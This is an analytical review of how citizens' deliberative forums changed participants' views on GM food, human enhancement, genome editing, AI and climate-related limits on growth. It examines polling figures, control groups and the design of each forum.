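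The organisers called these groups a "control" on the open meetings, but they weren't a control group in the usual sense, because they deliberated too. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend objected in *Nature* to using them as evidence that the activists' views were close to the public's. According to The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, the organisers then played down that claim and stressed the value of tracking how the groups' views changed.

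National polls don't settle whether the news caused the small groups' views to harden, because the results appear to conflict. According to Ipsos, opposition to GM food fell from 56% in February 2003 to 46% in June and 36% after the debate. The wider public therefore seems to have softened while the small groups hardened, which would make the news a less likely cause. But on another question in the final survey, the share of people concerned about GM food was 51%, up from 37% in 2002, although the 2002 survey called it "genetically engineered" food and asked only 296 people.

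Rowe and colleagues found that people enjoyed the national meetings and thought the organisers ran them competently, but most of their other findings were critical. The participants were unrepresentative and more negative about GM food than the public. The debate had too little time and money, and the evaluators received the steering board's objectives only after the first preparatory workshop. Some objectives, such as being "innovative", were impossible to measure. The debate also had little influence on the policy that followed, as participants had suspected at the time. The Open University notes that there was similar confusion about how the conclusions of Britain's first national consensus conference, on plant biotechnology in the 1990s, would influence policy.

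### The American forum on human enhancement

The 2008 National Citizens' Technology Forum discussed the use of nanotechnology and related fields to improve healthy people's abilities, for example with brain implants. Its 74 participants met online and at universities in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California. They had a 61-page briefing and a month of discussion, which was far more help than GM Nation gave its participants.

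Hamlett and colleagues report that the share who were at least somewhat certain the benefits would exceed the risks fell from 82% before the forum to 66% after it. This seems to contradict Cobb's finding that the share expecting net benefits doubled. The most likely explanation is that Hamlett's figures leave out everyone who didn't take a side. Among the people in Cobb's table who expected either net benefits or net risks, 79% expected net benefits before the forum and 62% after it, which is close to Hamlett's figures.

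Much the same seems to have happened with a question about who should pay for enhancements. Support for making medical insurers pay fell from 74% to 55% in one account and from 40% to 38% in the other. Leaving out the people who were unsure gives almost exactly the larger fall. Both sets of figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of what deliberation did. In the whole group, the share expecting net risks grew by 22 points and the share expecting net benefits by 23. Balanced information similarly divided the readers in Kahan's experiment on nanotechnology.

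Opinions of particular enhancements moved more clearly. Cobb gives these figures for the people who answered both times.

| Application | Oppose, before | Oppose, after | Support, before | Support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants that send information from one person's brain to another's | 30% | 51% | 31% | 11% |
| Sending information to a person's brain during sleep | 27% | 40% | 37% | 26% |
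| Drugs given to prisoners to prevent escapes | 41% | 51% | 34% | 26% |
| Bionic eyes with extreme zoom | 14% | 36% | 32% | 29% |
| Implants that detect disease early | 1% | 3% | 89% | 89% |

Support for brain-to-brain implants fell by almost two-thirds, though the share of people taking a side barely changed, from about 61% before the forum to 62% afterwards. That is hard to explain as people just forming a first opinion. On bionic eyes, by contrast, opposition rose by 22 points while support fell by only three, so most of the new opponents had probably been undecided. The change on prisoners wasn't statistically significant.

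The briefing may have caused some of this opposition. It included fictional scenes from the future, which scientists had checked for technical plausibility. One described a brain chip that leaves its owner unable to sleep without a magnetic cage locked to the head and neck. Another described a system that tracks people through the DNA in sewage. Participants who turned against brain implants after reading these scenes may have been rejecting that particular chip, and might have accepted one without this side effect.

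The forum's question about public funding came closest to measuring views on pace. Participants rated how government spending on enhancement research should change, from 1 (dramatically lower) to 11 (dramatically higher). The average rating fell from 7.3 to 6.3. Government spending is a better proxy for pace here than it would be for AI, because the US government had its own large nanotechnology programme.

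Hamlett and colleagues describe support for funding as reduced but still strong. "Strong" seems generous. The midpoint of the scale, 6, presumably means no change, so the average participant went from wanting a moderate increase to wanting hardly any. Support was strong only in comparison with space exploration. When participants had to choose between the two, 81% still preferred to spend on enhancement, down from 90%.

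The questionnaire also asked about spending on health services, new energy sources, space and weapons. Support for spending on enhancement fell more than support for any of these. The forum had no control group, but this comparison makes it unlikely that participants had simply turned against public spending during the month.

Another weakness is that the volunteers were politically unrepresentative. About 44% were Democrats and 9% Republicans, compared with 36% and 27% of Americans. The organisers tried to attract more Republicans and failed. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the results. Cobb points out that the pattern in the table matches representative polls, in which Americans support enhancements only when closely tied to health. A more balanced group might therefore have reached similar conclusions about the applications, though perhaps not about public spending.

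Cobb also checked whether the groups had pushed their members to extremes. On risks and benefits, only the Arizona group moved further in the direction it already leaned, and the change wasn't significant. Four of the six groups started out hopeful and became slightly more so, but none of those changes was significant either. Some comparisons included as few as six people, so a real effect would be easy to miss. What people learned didn't explain how their opinions changed. The average participant answered 4.0 of six factual questions correctly before the forum and 5.3 after it, but participants' scores didn't predict their views. The test asked about topics such as the definition of nanotechnology, which may have little to do with whether someone wants a brain implant.

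### Citizens' juries on genome editing

Genome editing means changing the DNA in living cells. Doctors could use it to treat a patient, but editing an embryo is more controversial because the future person's descendants could inherit the change.

In June 2021, 23 Australians spent four days in Canberra deciding under what conditions they might accept various kinds of genome editing. Their interim report, reproduced in *Genome Editing* (2021), describes substantial changes of position, "tending toward greater interest and acceptance". Participants still disagreed on many points, especially about changes that children could inherit. They also said they had needed more time and more witnesses who were critical of the technology, so the choice of witnesses may have caused some of the shift in views.

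One juror, quoted in the Australian Department of Health's *Is human gene editing good for our health?*, was amazed at how far the technology had come in a short time without public discussion. The Australian jury called for more research, including on inherited changes, whereas with AI people often treat such surprise as a reason to slow down.

The British jury met in September 2022 to discuss whether there were "any circumstances" in which the government should consider legalising embryo editing for serious genetic conditions. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) describes the jurors as 21 people with personal experience of genetic disease. At the end of the second day, 16 said yes, two said no and three didn't know. They voted again on the third and fourth days, on a scale from 0 to 10.

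| Position on the scale | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 (10 = the government should be actively debating a change now) | 5 | 13 |
| 8 (consider a change, but only with strong guarantees and conditions) | 9 | 4 |
| 6 or 7 (6 = uncertain, but leaning towards yes) | 5 | 2 |
| 2 or 3 (2 = perhaps in the future, but not now) | 2 | 2 |

The average score rose from 7.4 to 8.2, mostly because of movement among jurors who already supported a change. The organisers summarise the last vote as 17 to 4, but two of the four were leaning towards yes. The two clear opponents chose "not now", and nobody chose "never". The scale therefore partly measured views on timing, but it did not separate them from other concerns. A juror who moved from 8 to 10 might have wanted the debate sooner, or might have cared less about guarantees.

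Jurors who favoured a change worried that delay would take options away from future generations. One living with constant pain asked how much more suffering people needed to see. Some of these jurors were living with the harm of waiting, which most members of an ordinary panel on the pace of technology would have to imagine. Other jurors with genetic conditions felt that the debate itself implied their lives were worth less, and opponents of the change feared that editing would worsen inequalities facing disabled people.

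The jury's results can't show how much four days of deliberation changed members' minds, because nobody voted at the start. Members first voted after hearing two days of evidence, and some then complained that the word "any" made the question leading and hard to answer with a no. The organisers had also told them to assume that editing would become perfectly accurate, which kept the discussion on ethics but removed one of the main reasons for going slowly.

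The jurors were not a cross-section of the British public. The organisers wanted patients' views, so they recruited through a charity for people with genetic conditions and gave extra places to those who had considered having embryos tested. Some jurors felt that people disabled from birth were under-represented. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023), by independent evaluators, identifies the shortage of time as the main source of pressure.

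A panel drawn from many countries would avoid some of these problems. *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*, a 2020 proposal in *Science*, called for one because national rules differ and a practice that one country bans may move to another. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, still lists the resulting global assembly as ongoing.

### A halt, conditions or different spending

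Outside GM Nation's open debate, few participants wanted to stop a technology altogether. The table sets out what they asked for.

| Deliberation | Halt | Conditions | Money and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM Nation, feedback forms | 54% never wanted GM crops grown in the UK | 18% would accept them only with no risk of cross-contamination | 13% wanted more research before any decision |
| GM Nation, small groups | No; they preferred delay | Trials, firm regulation and proven benefits to society | More research from sources they could trust |
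| American forum | No general halt | All six sites wanted effective regulation; five wanted careful safety monitoring | Five sites put treating disease ahead of enhancement |
| Australian jury | A ban on enhancement | Strict regulation, fair access and public involvement in approvals | More research on inherited changes |
| British jury | No, but no use for enhancement | 15 recommendations, including editing only where no alternative exists | Access through publicly funded health services |

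The purpose of the technology seems to explain these answers better than any general effect of deliberation. GM Nation's small groups became more convinced of the medical benefits of GM while their worries about other aspects of it grew. The Americans turned against bionic eyes and brain implants, but 89% backed the early detection of disease both before and after deliberating. Both juries accepted medical editing, with conditions, and rejected enhancement. If the organisers had asked only about "biotechnology", these views would have partly cancelled out. A question about the pace of "AI" could easily hide a similar split, for example between views on medical diagnosis and views on the automation of jobs.

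Participants also wanted different speeds for research and for use, which a single question about whether to speed up or slow down would not have shown. The Australians wanted research on inherited changes to continue without gradually leading to clinical use. Many of the British jurors wanted research to continue at the same pace, but they listed many things the government should put in place before changing the law. Five of the six American groups wanted public and private investment to continue alongside the monitoring.

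The results show much less clearly how long participants were prepared to wait. Participants in GM Nation suggested varying periods of delay, until research could remove the risks or reduce them to an acceptable level. The British jury asked for a clear plan and timeline, but some of its other conditions, such as equal access to health services, could take decades to meet. Organisers could find out what people would give up by asking whether the technology should go ahead anyway if a condition still hasn't been met in five years.

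## Results on artificial intelligence

On average, people think somewhat better of AI after deliberating about it, but they also want more control over how companies and other people use it. The best evidence for this comes from deliberative polls, whose organisers have asked about benefits, products and rules rather than speed. Members of citizens' assemblies have discussed speed more openly.

### Opinions of AI before and after deliberation

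Meta has held three deliberative polls on AI with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. They covered chatbots in 2023, AI agents (software that carries out tasks for users) in 2024, and AI glasses in 2025. Each time, participants said whether AI had a positive impact on their everyday life, their work environment and their personal life, and the organisers combined the answers into a single measure. The lab reports the share of participants who saw a positive impact.

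| Year | Country | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
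| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

The share rose in all nine countries, though it hardly moved in South Africa. In the United States, participants in the 2025 forum were 11.6 points less positive than those in the 2023 forum before deliberating, and 7.2 points less positive afterwards. (The laboratory's text gives the second gap as 9.7 points, which doesn't match its table.) The 2025 participants were still less positive after a weekend of deliberation than the 2023 participants were before theirs, so worsening opinion between the forums, or differences between the two samples, had a larger effect than deliberation did.

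Control groups answered questionnaires at all three forums, but the published comparisons omit this question. Chang and colleagues compare changes among participants and controls only on the 36 proposals about chatbots, and the report on AI glasses compares the groups only before the event. The organisers may well have the missing figures. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary of the 2024 forum, describes the participants and controls as balanced in their attitudes toward AI, so the controls must have answered some questions of this kind.

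The smaller increases are doubtful until somebody publishes those figures. In 2023, the changes in Brazil, Germany and the United States were significant at the 0.05 level but not at 0.01, even before subtracting any change in the control group. Part of the rise may also come from people who had no view at the start, as on one of the questions about AI glasses. Still, chance alone can't easily explain ten increases out of ten.

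Participants did not simply become fonder of AI. In 2023, they also said whether they agreed with eight statements about chatbots. The share of Americans who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69%, and the share of Germans who agreed that chatbots raise privacy concerns rose from 59% to 69%. Over the same weekend, the share of Spaniards who thought chatbots were saving companies a lot of time and resources rose from 74% to 84%. (The significance markers for these statements look unreliable. Chang and colleagues mark a 2.9-point rise in Brazil on the statement about bias as significant, but not the American rise of 11.7 points.)

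The 2024 participants became less likely to see proactive agents as intrusive. They also became less convinced that AI would reduce loneliness, whereas agreement with a similar statement about chatbots had risen in 2023. Deliberation evidently doesn't shift every opinion about AI in a fixed direction.

In the 2023 results on the proposals, which do allow for the control group, changes in support depended a good deal on whether users would know what the chatbot was doing. Brazilians became less willing to let chatbots, without telling the user, draw on past conversations (−1.15 on a scale from 0 to 10) or be as humanlike as possible (−0.52). Spaniards became more willing to let chatbots use past conversations if users know and can delete the record (+0.99), and to let them be humanlike if users know (+0.70). Germans and Spaniards both became more willing to accept chatbots that respond to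 emotional cues if users know (+0.62 and +0.61, respectively). Results from one country are therefore not enough to show whether deliberation makes people more or less cautious.

Participants in the 2024 forum expressed similar preferences on its 19 proposals. They wanted to actively choose what an agent remembers about them, rather than accept a default or be asked only once. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything.

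### Rules for AI glasses

Participants in the 2025 forum considered who should decide how people use AI glasses. Deliberation made the option of having no rules much less popular for use outside the home.

| Where people would use the glasses | Support for no rules, before | After | Change in average rating (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In public | 35.8% | 24.3% | −1.04 |
| In public, in a future where many people wear them | 31.6% | 26.2% | −0.60 |
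| At work or school | 26.8% | 17.4% | −1.13 |
| In private | 46.8% | 45.4% | −0.26 (not significant) |

Among those with a view, support fell even further than in the first row, from 39% to 24%, so the fall in that row does not come from undecided people making up their minds. Participants mentioned privacy and personal rights. The published results don't subtract the control group's change, but a fall this large over one event would be surprising without some effect from the discussion or the briefing.

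Most participants (64.5%) opposed having no rules, but fewer wanted the government to write them. After deliberating, 39% supported letting governments decide how people use the glasses in public, and the average rating of that option barely changed. Participants doubted the government's motives and competence, and whether anyone could enforce such rules. A larger share, 68%, supported letting people decide for themselves based on social norms, so at least 32% must have both supported this option and opposed having no rules. They may have taken "rules" to mean something like good manners. At work and school, where somebody is already in charge, support for letting the institution decide rose from 63% to 80%.

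Another set of questions did concern timing. Participants rated whether AI glasses should always process their surroundings and automatically select what to record, once for the present and once for a future ten years away in which people commonly wear them. Before deliberating, 18% supported this for the present and 22% for the future. Afterwards, both figures were about 16%. Many participants expected the technology to handle autonomous recording better in ten years, but some also worried that people would lose their autonomy and their ability to think critically. Most opponents, then, objected to the feature itself, and a ten-year delay would not have satisfied them.

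Organisers of a panel on the pace of technological change could use this method to distinguish people who want a technology delayed from those who never want it. They would need to ask about the same system at two dates and change nothing else, because the ten-year question changed both the date and the number of people wearing the glasses.

The participants learned more about terms than about how the technology works. The share who could identify a description of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, rose from 51% before the event to 79% afterwards. The share who knew what kind of data language models use barely changed, from 12% to 13%. This gap in knowledge matters little for a decision on where people may wear smart glasses, but it would matter more for a question about the speed of research, where people's answers may depend on what they expect the next model to be able to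 do.

### Norway's poll on AI in public services

Unlike the positive-impact figures, the results of a Norwegian poll include published answers from a control group. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, asked people whether the authorities should use AI when deciding where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole. The researchers held two events, in June and September 2022, a few months before ChatGPT launched. Participants read about the subject, discussed it in randomly assigned groups and put their most popular questions to experts.

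The paper's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives the average support among 118 participants and 89 controls on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly).

| Use of AI | Participants before | Participants after | Control before | Control after | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 | +0.88 |
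| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 | +0.80 |
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 | +0.97 |

The control group's views hardly changed, so deliberation accounts for nearly all of the participants' change. (The supplement's regressions give slightly larger effects, between 0.85 and 1.00, though the labels for refugees and parole appear to be swapped.) The shifts are large, equivalent to about 1.3 to 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is more than any effect in Meta's 2023 forum. On parole, where an error could keep someone in prison or release someone dangerous, the average participant moved from mild opposition to mild support.

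The question also comes closer than most to measuring views on pace, because people who move from opposing the use of AI in parole decisions to supporting it now want the authorities to adopt something they previously wanted left alone. But the questionnaire didn't cover when the authorities should adopt it or what tests should come first.

The sample had some weaknesses. About 61% of participants had a higher education, compared with 36% of the people the researchers drew from the population but who did not take part. The researchers got almost identical results when they reweighted the answers by age, gender and county, but they did not adjust for education. Participants also initially reported slightly more knowledge of AI than the control group.

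Arnesen and colleagues link the change to what participants learned about the particular uses. The wider project, fAIrgov, also surveyed the Norwegian public over several years, and its findings give this explanation some support. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* ("Is the Norwegian public sector ready for the AI revolution?"), a conference page from the project, reports that knowledge of AI and support for its use have risen together among citizens. In another of the project's surveys, of about 9,000 people, public administrators reported more knowledge of AI than citizens or elected politicians did and were the keenest to use it in settling refugees. But administrators might like AI because it would save them work, so the survey can't establish that knowledge made them keen.

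People who support the use of AI may still have a poor opinion of the officials who use it. In an experiment with 4,569 Norwegians, also listed by fAIrgov, participants saw public servants who used AI as less warm and less competent. A government that moved quickly because a panel approved could still lose some public trust.

### Three other explanations for the improvement

Meta's sponsorship doesn't seem necessary for deliberation to improve opinions of AI, though it may have added to the effect. Meta paid for the forums in which opinions improved and chose their topics, and participants may have wanted to be polite about its industry. But opinions improved more in the Norwegian project, which the Research Council of Norway funded. The 2025 participants in Meta's forums also turned against allowing AI glasses in public without rules, even though Meta sells them. The Norwegian poll doesn't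 rule out bias in the method itself, because James Fishkin and Alice Siu of the Stanford laboratory worked on both projects, and any bias they introduce in every briefing would affect both.

Participants may also have become more positive because they tried a chatbot, rather than because of anything they heard. The share who had ever used ChatGPT or something similar rose between the two questionnaires in every country in the 2023 forum. Someone who has just used a chatbot to write a difficult letter may find it easier to say that AI improves their daily life than someone who has never used one.

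As a rough check on this explanation, suppose that only people who had just tried a chatbot for the first time changed their minds. The last column shows how many of them would have had to switch to a positive view to produce the whole increase.

| Country | Rise in the share who had used a chatbot | Rise in the share who saw a positive impact | New users who would have had to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
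| Brazil | 12.3 points | 4.1 points | 33% |
| Germany | 7.3 points | 4.6 points | 63% |
| Spain | 9.4 points | 8.8 points | 94% |
| United States | 11.8 points | 4.6 points | 39% |

Increased use of AI could explain the rise in positive views in Brazil and the United States. It can't explain much of the rise in Spain, where 66% of participants saw a positive impact at the start. Some of the new Spanish users must already have held that view, so they could not have switched to it. The comparison across countries doesn't support the explanation either, since Brazil had the largest rise in use and the smallest rise in positive views.

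Using AI for the first time may still have contributed to the change everywhere. In Turkey in 2024, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. The 2025 forum gave participants a chatbot that answered questions about the briefing, and 56.5% of them used it. Organisers could find out by publishing the change separately for people who had used AI before, people who first tried it during the study and people who never did. They should do the same for the control group, because chatbot use was growing quickly in those years anyway.

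The explanation hardest to dismiss is the agenda. Participants in Meta's forums spent most of their time on how a product should behave, and almost every problem they discussed came with a proposed remedy, such as asking the user's permission. After a weekend of this, AI may well look manageable. A weekend spent discussing mass unemployment, or whether anyone could control a system more capable than people, might have the opposite effect. The Norwegian poll can't test this, because it also concerned particular uses with obvious ways to limit them.

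The agenda can't explain everything, because South African participants considered the same proposals as the Turks and Nigerians and their views hardly changed. But it is the most important of the three explanations for a sponsor interested in pace, since discussions of pace are much more likely to raise problems without an agreed remedy. The best test would be to recruit one sample and randomly assign half the groups to discuss chatbot settings and the other half the speed of research. If only the first half became more positive, the agenda would be responsible.

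### AI agents and Colorado's law

Meta co-sponsored another forum, on AI agents, in November 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the other companies involved. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these riskier uses when the agent had safeguards, such as needing approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants in both countries preferred agents that adapt to their culture, as long as the agent asks about it instead of guessing from their location or language.

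These findings suggest that people would accept different speeds of adoption for different tasks. They might accept an agent that reorders printer paper immediately, but one that moves someone's savings only once it has an approval step. However, the two summaries describe opinions without giving figures from before and after deliberation. "More open" may therefore mean that participants preferred an agent with safeguards to one without them, not that they changed their minds.

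A month earlier, the same laboratory had held a poll on the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, rather than chatbots. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that participants discussed AI at work, in health care and in housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal duties of the companies that build and use such systems. There were 202 participants from across the United States, with a control group of 273, and 52 from Colorado, with a control group of 67.

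Separate control groups are a strength, since Coloradans had probably heard more about the law in the news than other Americans. But the Colorado groups are very small. Judging by the significance tests for the AI glasses forum, the standard deviation of individual changes on a scale from 0 to 10 is about 3.5 points. With that much variation, the margin of error would be about 0.6 points for the national comparison and about 1.3 for the Colorado comparison. The largest effect among Americans in Meta's 2023 forum was 0.6 points, which would be too small to detect among Coloradans.

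Even support for delaying the law would be hard to interpret. Colorado's legislature passed it in 2024 and later postponed enforcement from February to June 30, 2026, according to Government Technology. A state working group then approved a framework for changing it. A participant who favoured the postponement might have wanted AI sooner or only wanted the legislature to fix badly written rules.

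### Assemblies that wrote recommendations

Some citizens' assemblies on AI have had broader agendas than the deliberative polls, so their members can say that AI is moving too fast even if nobody asks about its pace. But recommendations alone can't show that members changed their views, and a voting threshold can make the recommendations misleading. If an assembly adopts only proposals with at least 80% support, it will adopt one that 85% of members favoured throughout, but not one whose support rose from 40% to 79% during deliberation.

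Members also choose what to write about. If they don't mention speed, they may be content with it, divided on it or convinced that the sponsor can't affect it. Britain's People's Panel on AI, for example, brought together 11 members of the public around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It ended with recommendations on how to govern AI, which don't show how the members' views of its speed had changed.

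**French-speaking Switzerland.** In November 2025, 40 people met for four days over two weekends at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) contains their 20 proposals and a preamble, which says AI is developing "very rapidly, perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics".

The members' remedy was faster political action. In the preamble, they called on the authorities and the public to act without delay, and none of their 20 proposals was to slow the development of AI. Two would strengthen AI research or secure its funding. Others would create a federal office for AI, set up an independent body to audit ethical compliance and support people who lose their jobs. The proposal most likely to slow adoption is a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The members also wanted everyone to remain free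 not to use AI, which would let people adopt it at their own pace whatever the companies do.

The preamble's sentence about speed is weaker evidence of the members' views than the proposals, which members discussed and approved line by line, voting where they disagreed. The preamble summarises spontaneous remarks from the end of the assembly, so it doesn't show how many members thought AI was moving too fast for politics, or whether they had thought so beforehand.

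The organisers measured one change, in a final questionnaire completed by 39 members. Their average view of AI was more favourable than before, and the difference was statistically significant, but there was no control group. The result is still some evidence against the idea that people become more favourable to AI only when they discuss product settings, because these members had spent four days on jobs, copyright, cybercrime and the role of the state. It also means that favourability towards AI may be a poor proxy for views on its pace, since the same group endorsed a report suggesting that AI may be developing too fast.

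The organiser had an interest in the outcome too. EPFL's AI Center paid for the assembly together with a foundation, and one of its professors gave the introductory talk and spoke again on the second day. Two national politicians and a speaker from another organisation also addressed the members. The proposal on research funding names EPFL as a possible recipient. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so few seem to have felt any pressure, but they could not easily have noticed if arguments were left out.

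Before the assembly, the organisers surveyed 734 residents of the region, including the future members. Of these, 37% had a positive view of AI's impact on society, 31% had a negative view and 70% wanted the authorities to regulate its development strictly. Some of the assembly's demands for oversight were therefore probably popular before anyone deliberated. Publishing the 40 members' answers to the regulation question would show whether deliberation added to their support for strict regulation.

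In May and June 2026, residents of Snohomish County, Washington, met for three weekends to advise on how their local government should use AI. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says the organisers posted 15,000 letters and began with 40 people. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives 40, and adds that members approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. But KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) and Sanford's *Cascade PBS reporting prompts “Civic Assembly” in Snohomish County* (2026) both give 29 members. The lower figure may leave out people who dropped out.

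The number of votes cast matters because a recommendation needed 80% support. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace an entire department or type of job, received 79%. That percentage fits 23 votes out of 29, in which case one more vote would have carried it, but it can't come from 40 votes. The assembly's final report listed the 35 successful recommendations and, in a separate category, proposals with more than 50% support, so readers can also see what fell just short, including this restriction.

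The 35 recommendations mostly concern how the county should use AI. For example, they call for people to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when AI has helped to answer residents' emails, and a new board to classify systems by risk. In *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy, describes this as a cautious approach to innovation. The county council formally recognised the assembly's work in July, as Richmond (2026) reports in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*.

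One idea from the discussions would have affected speed more directly. A group proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit finds to be wrong more than 15% of the time, and others wanted a limit closer to 5%. Although such a limit does not set a pace, a lower one would make the county wait longer for a system that qualifies. Officials could also check whether a system meets the limit, whereas a request to "go slower" gives them nothing to check.

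The members' remit was the county's own use of AI, much of which was already in place. They learned that the county used AI to read licence plates and assist emergency call handlers, and one asked why the assembly was meeting if the county was already using these tools. Members who wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres felt that the facilitators kept steering them back to their remit. The recommendations these members wrote on data centres went into an appendix. The near-absence of speed from the main recommendations is therefore weak evidence that members were happy with the pace.

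Some participants described their views to a KNKX reporter. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, thought at the outset that the country was "getting way too ahead of ourselves". Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, had hoped to make the county more efficient, but said by the third weekend that he had come to consider social effects and fairness as well. Hillary Moralez had arrived hoping to "basically just stop everything" and came to see that AI could help with services such as translation.

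These are sincere accounts from a few people chosen by a journalist, so they can't establish how views changed across the whole assembly. Moralez's account is also ambiguous. She said she now understood that stopping everything was "completely not an option", which could mean that she no longer wanted to stop AI, or that she still wanted to but had concluded that a county council couldn't do it. A private questionnaire on the first and last days could have distinguished between the two by asking members how fast they wanted the county to adopt AI and how fast they expected it to.

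## Results on economic growth and costs borne for the future

Few mini-publics have discussed economic growth as such. Most of the evidence on whether deliberation makes people more willing to accept slower growth comes from climate policy, where people pay now and much of the benefit comes later. Members of climate assemblies often recommend that everyone reduce some kind of consumption, but they disagree more about measures that could cut output or incomes. The studies that measured change found that people became more eager to act for future generations. Any change in their willingness to pay for such action seems to depend on whether they discussed the cost.

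### Recommendations to use less

A government can cut emissions from cars by promoting electric ones or by getting people to drive less. Researchers call the second approach sufficiency. *Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation* (Lage, Thema and colleagues, 2023) defines it as an absolute reduction in consumption and production, by changing how people live, that still leaves everyone with enough.

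One study covered the recommendations of 11 European climate assemblies, ten of them national and one for the whole EU, with between 30 and 200 members each. One researcher coded each country's documents, and a second read them and checked every entry. Of the 860 recommendations on cutting emissions, 332 (39%) involved sufficiency. Eight of the countries had written national energy and climate plans for the EU. In those countries, sufficiency made up 40% of the assemblies' recommendations (240 of 596) but only 8% of the policies in the governments' plans (66 of 812).

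Some of the recommendations would have restricted people and businesses considerably.

| Assembly | Recommendation | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Ban highly damaging goods and restrict advertising of products that harm the climate | 100% |
| Germany | Limit the number of livestock per hectare | 93% |
| Germany | Require a warranty of at least ten years on electrical appliances | 91% |
| Luxembourg | Give financial support to villages that want to grow less | 100% |
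| Scotland | Tax flights at a rate that rises the more often someone flies | 78% |
| Spain | Cut the standard working week to 30 or 32 hours, to reduce commuting | 93% |

The definition of sufficiency is broad. Investment in railways counts if it draws people out of their cars, and only 37% of the sufficiency recommendations on transport aimed at an overall reduction, such as fewer flights. Lage and colleagues applied the same definition to the governments' plans, so its breadth doesn't explain the gap between those plans and the recommendations.

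They suggest several other explanations. The plans follow an EU template with chapters on renewable energy and efficiency but none on sufficiency. Assembly members don't face re-election and attract less lobbying than politicians do. They also have less time and expertise to work out what a policy would do to the economy, so they may have recommended some measures without realising how much those measures would cost.

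As with the assemblies on AI, recommendations alone can't show that deliberation changed members' minds. Lage and colleagues cite representative surveys in Germany and France that also found support for more sufficiency and regulation, so many members may have arrived with these views. The average approval rate of 93% for sufficiency measures is also weak evidence of change, because it leaves out proposals that fewer than half the members supported and includes the Austrian and Luxembourg assemblies, which worked by consensus and so have rates at or near 100%.

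Support for using less is also only an indirect measure of willingness to accept slower growth. Someone whose washing machine lasts twice as long buys fewer washing machines but can spend the savings on something else. Lage and colleagues cite one assessment in which sufficiency was good for the economy as a whole. A member could therefore have voted for every measure in the table while expecting growth to continue as before.

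### The French vote on a shorter working week

Members of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate voted on a measure more directly linked to growth. CESE, the advisory council that organised the convention, brought together 150 people chosen by lot, who worked for more than eight months and finished in June 2020. Their mandate, according to CESE's *Après 8 mois de travail, la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020), was to find ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice.

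The convention produced 59 recommendations involving sufficiency, more than any other assembly that Lage and colleagues examined. Members wanted less use of private cars, for example, and an end to domestic flights on routes with a quick enough train. (The government adopted the flight ban in a weaker form, and took up only 18 of the 149 recommendations unchanged, by the count of Carbone 4, a consultancy.)

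The Irish Times' *Macron to receive citizens convention members following climate report* reports that the vast majority of proposals won more than 90% of the vote, and that 99.3% of members backed a referendum on making "ecocide", or grave damage to the environment, a crime. Support was lower for a constitutional amendment to stop other rights and freedoms from jeopardising the environment, which passed with 76%, according to Baumann (2020) in *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly*. Cutting the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h passed with only 60%.

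The only proposal that failed was to shorten the working week from 35 hours to 28. The Connexion's *French climate convention voters reject 28 hour work week* reports that 65% of members voted against it. If output per hour stayed the same, working 20% fewer hours would cut output by 20%, so this proposal probably had the greatest potential to slow growth.

The vote doesn't show, however, that members valued growth above the climate. The proposal was to cut hours without cutting pay, which would have made each hour of work 25% more expensive for employers, so members never considered the simpler exchange of a lower income for more free time and lower emissions. France was also in an economic crisis. One member told a reporter that sharing work was a lovely idea but impossible in the circumstances, and that she had worked 50 hours a week all her life. A supporter replied that the change would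 not take effect until 2030. Modern Ghana quotes another member who thought the measure fell outside their mandate on greenhouse gases, and reports that others wanted a separate convention on labour.

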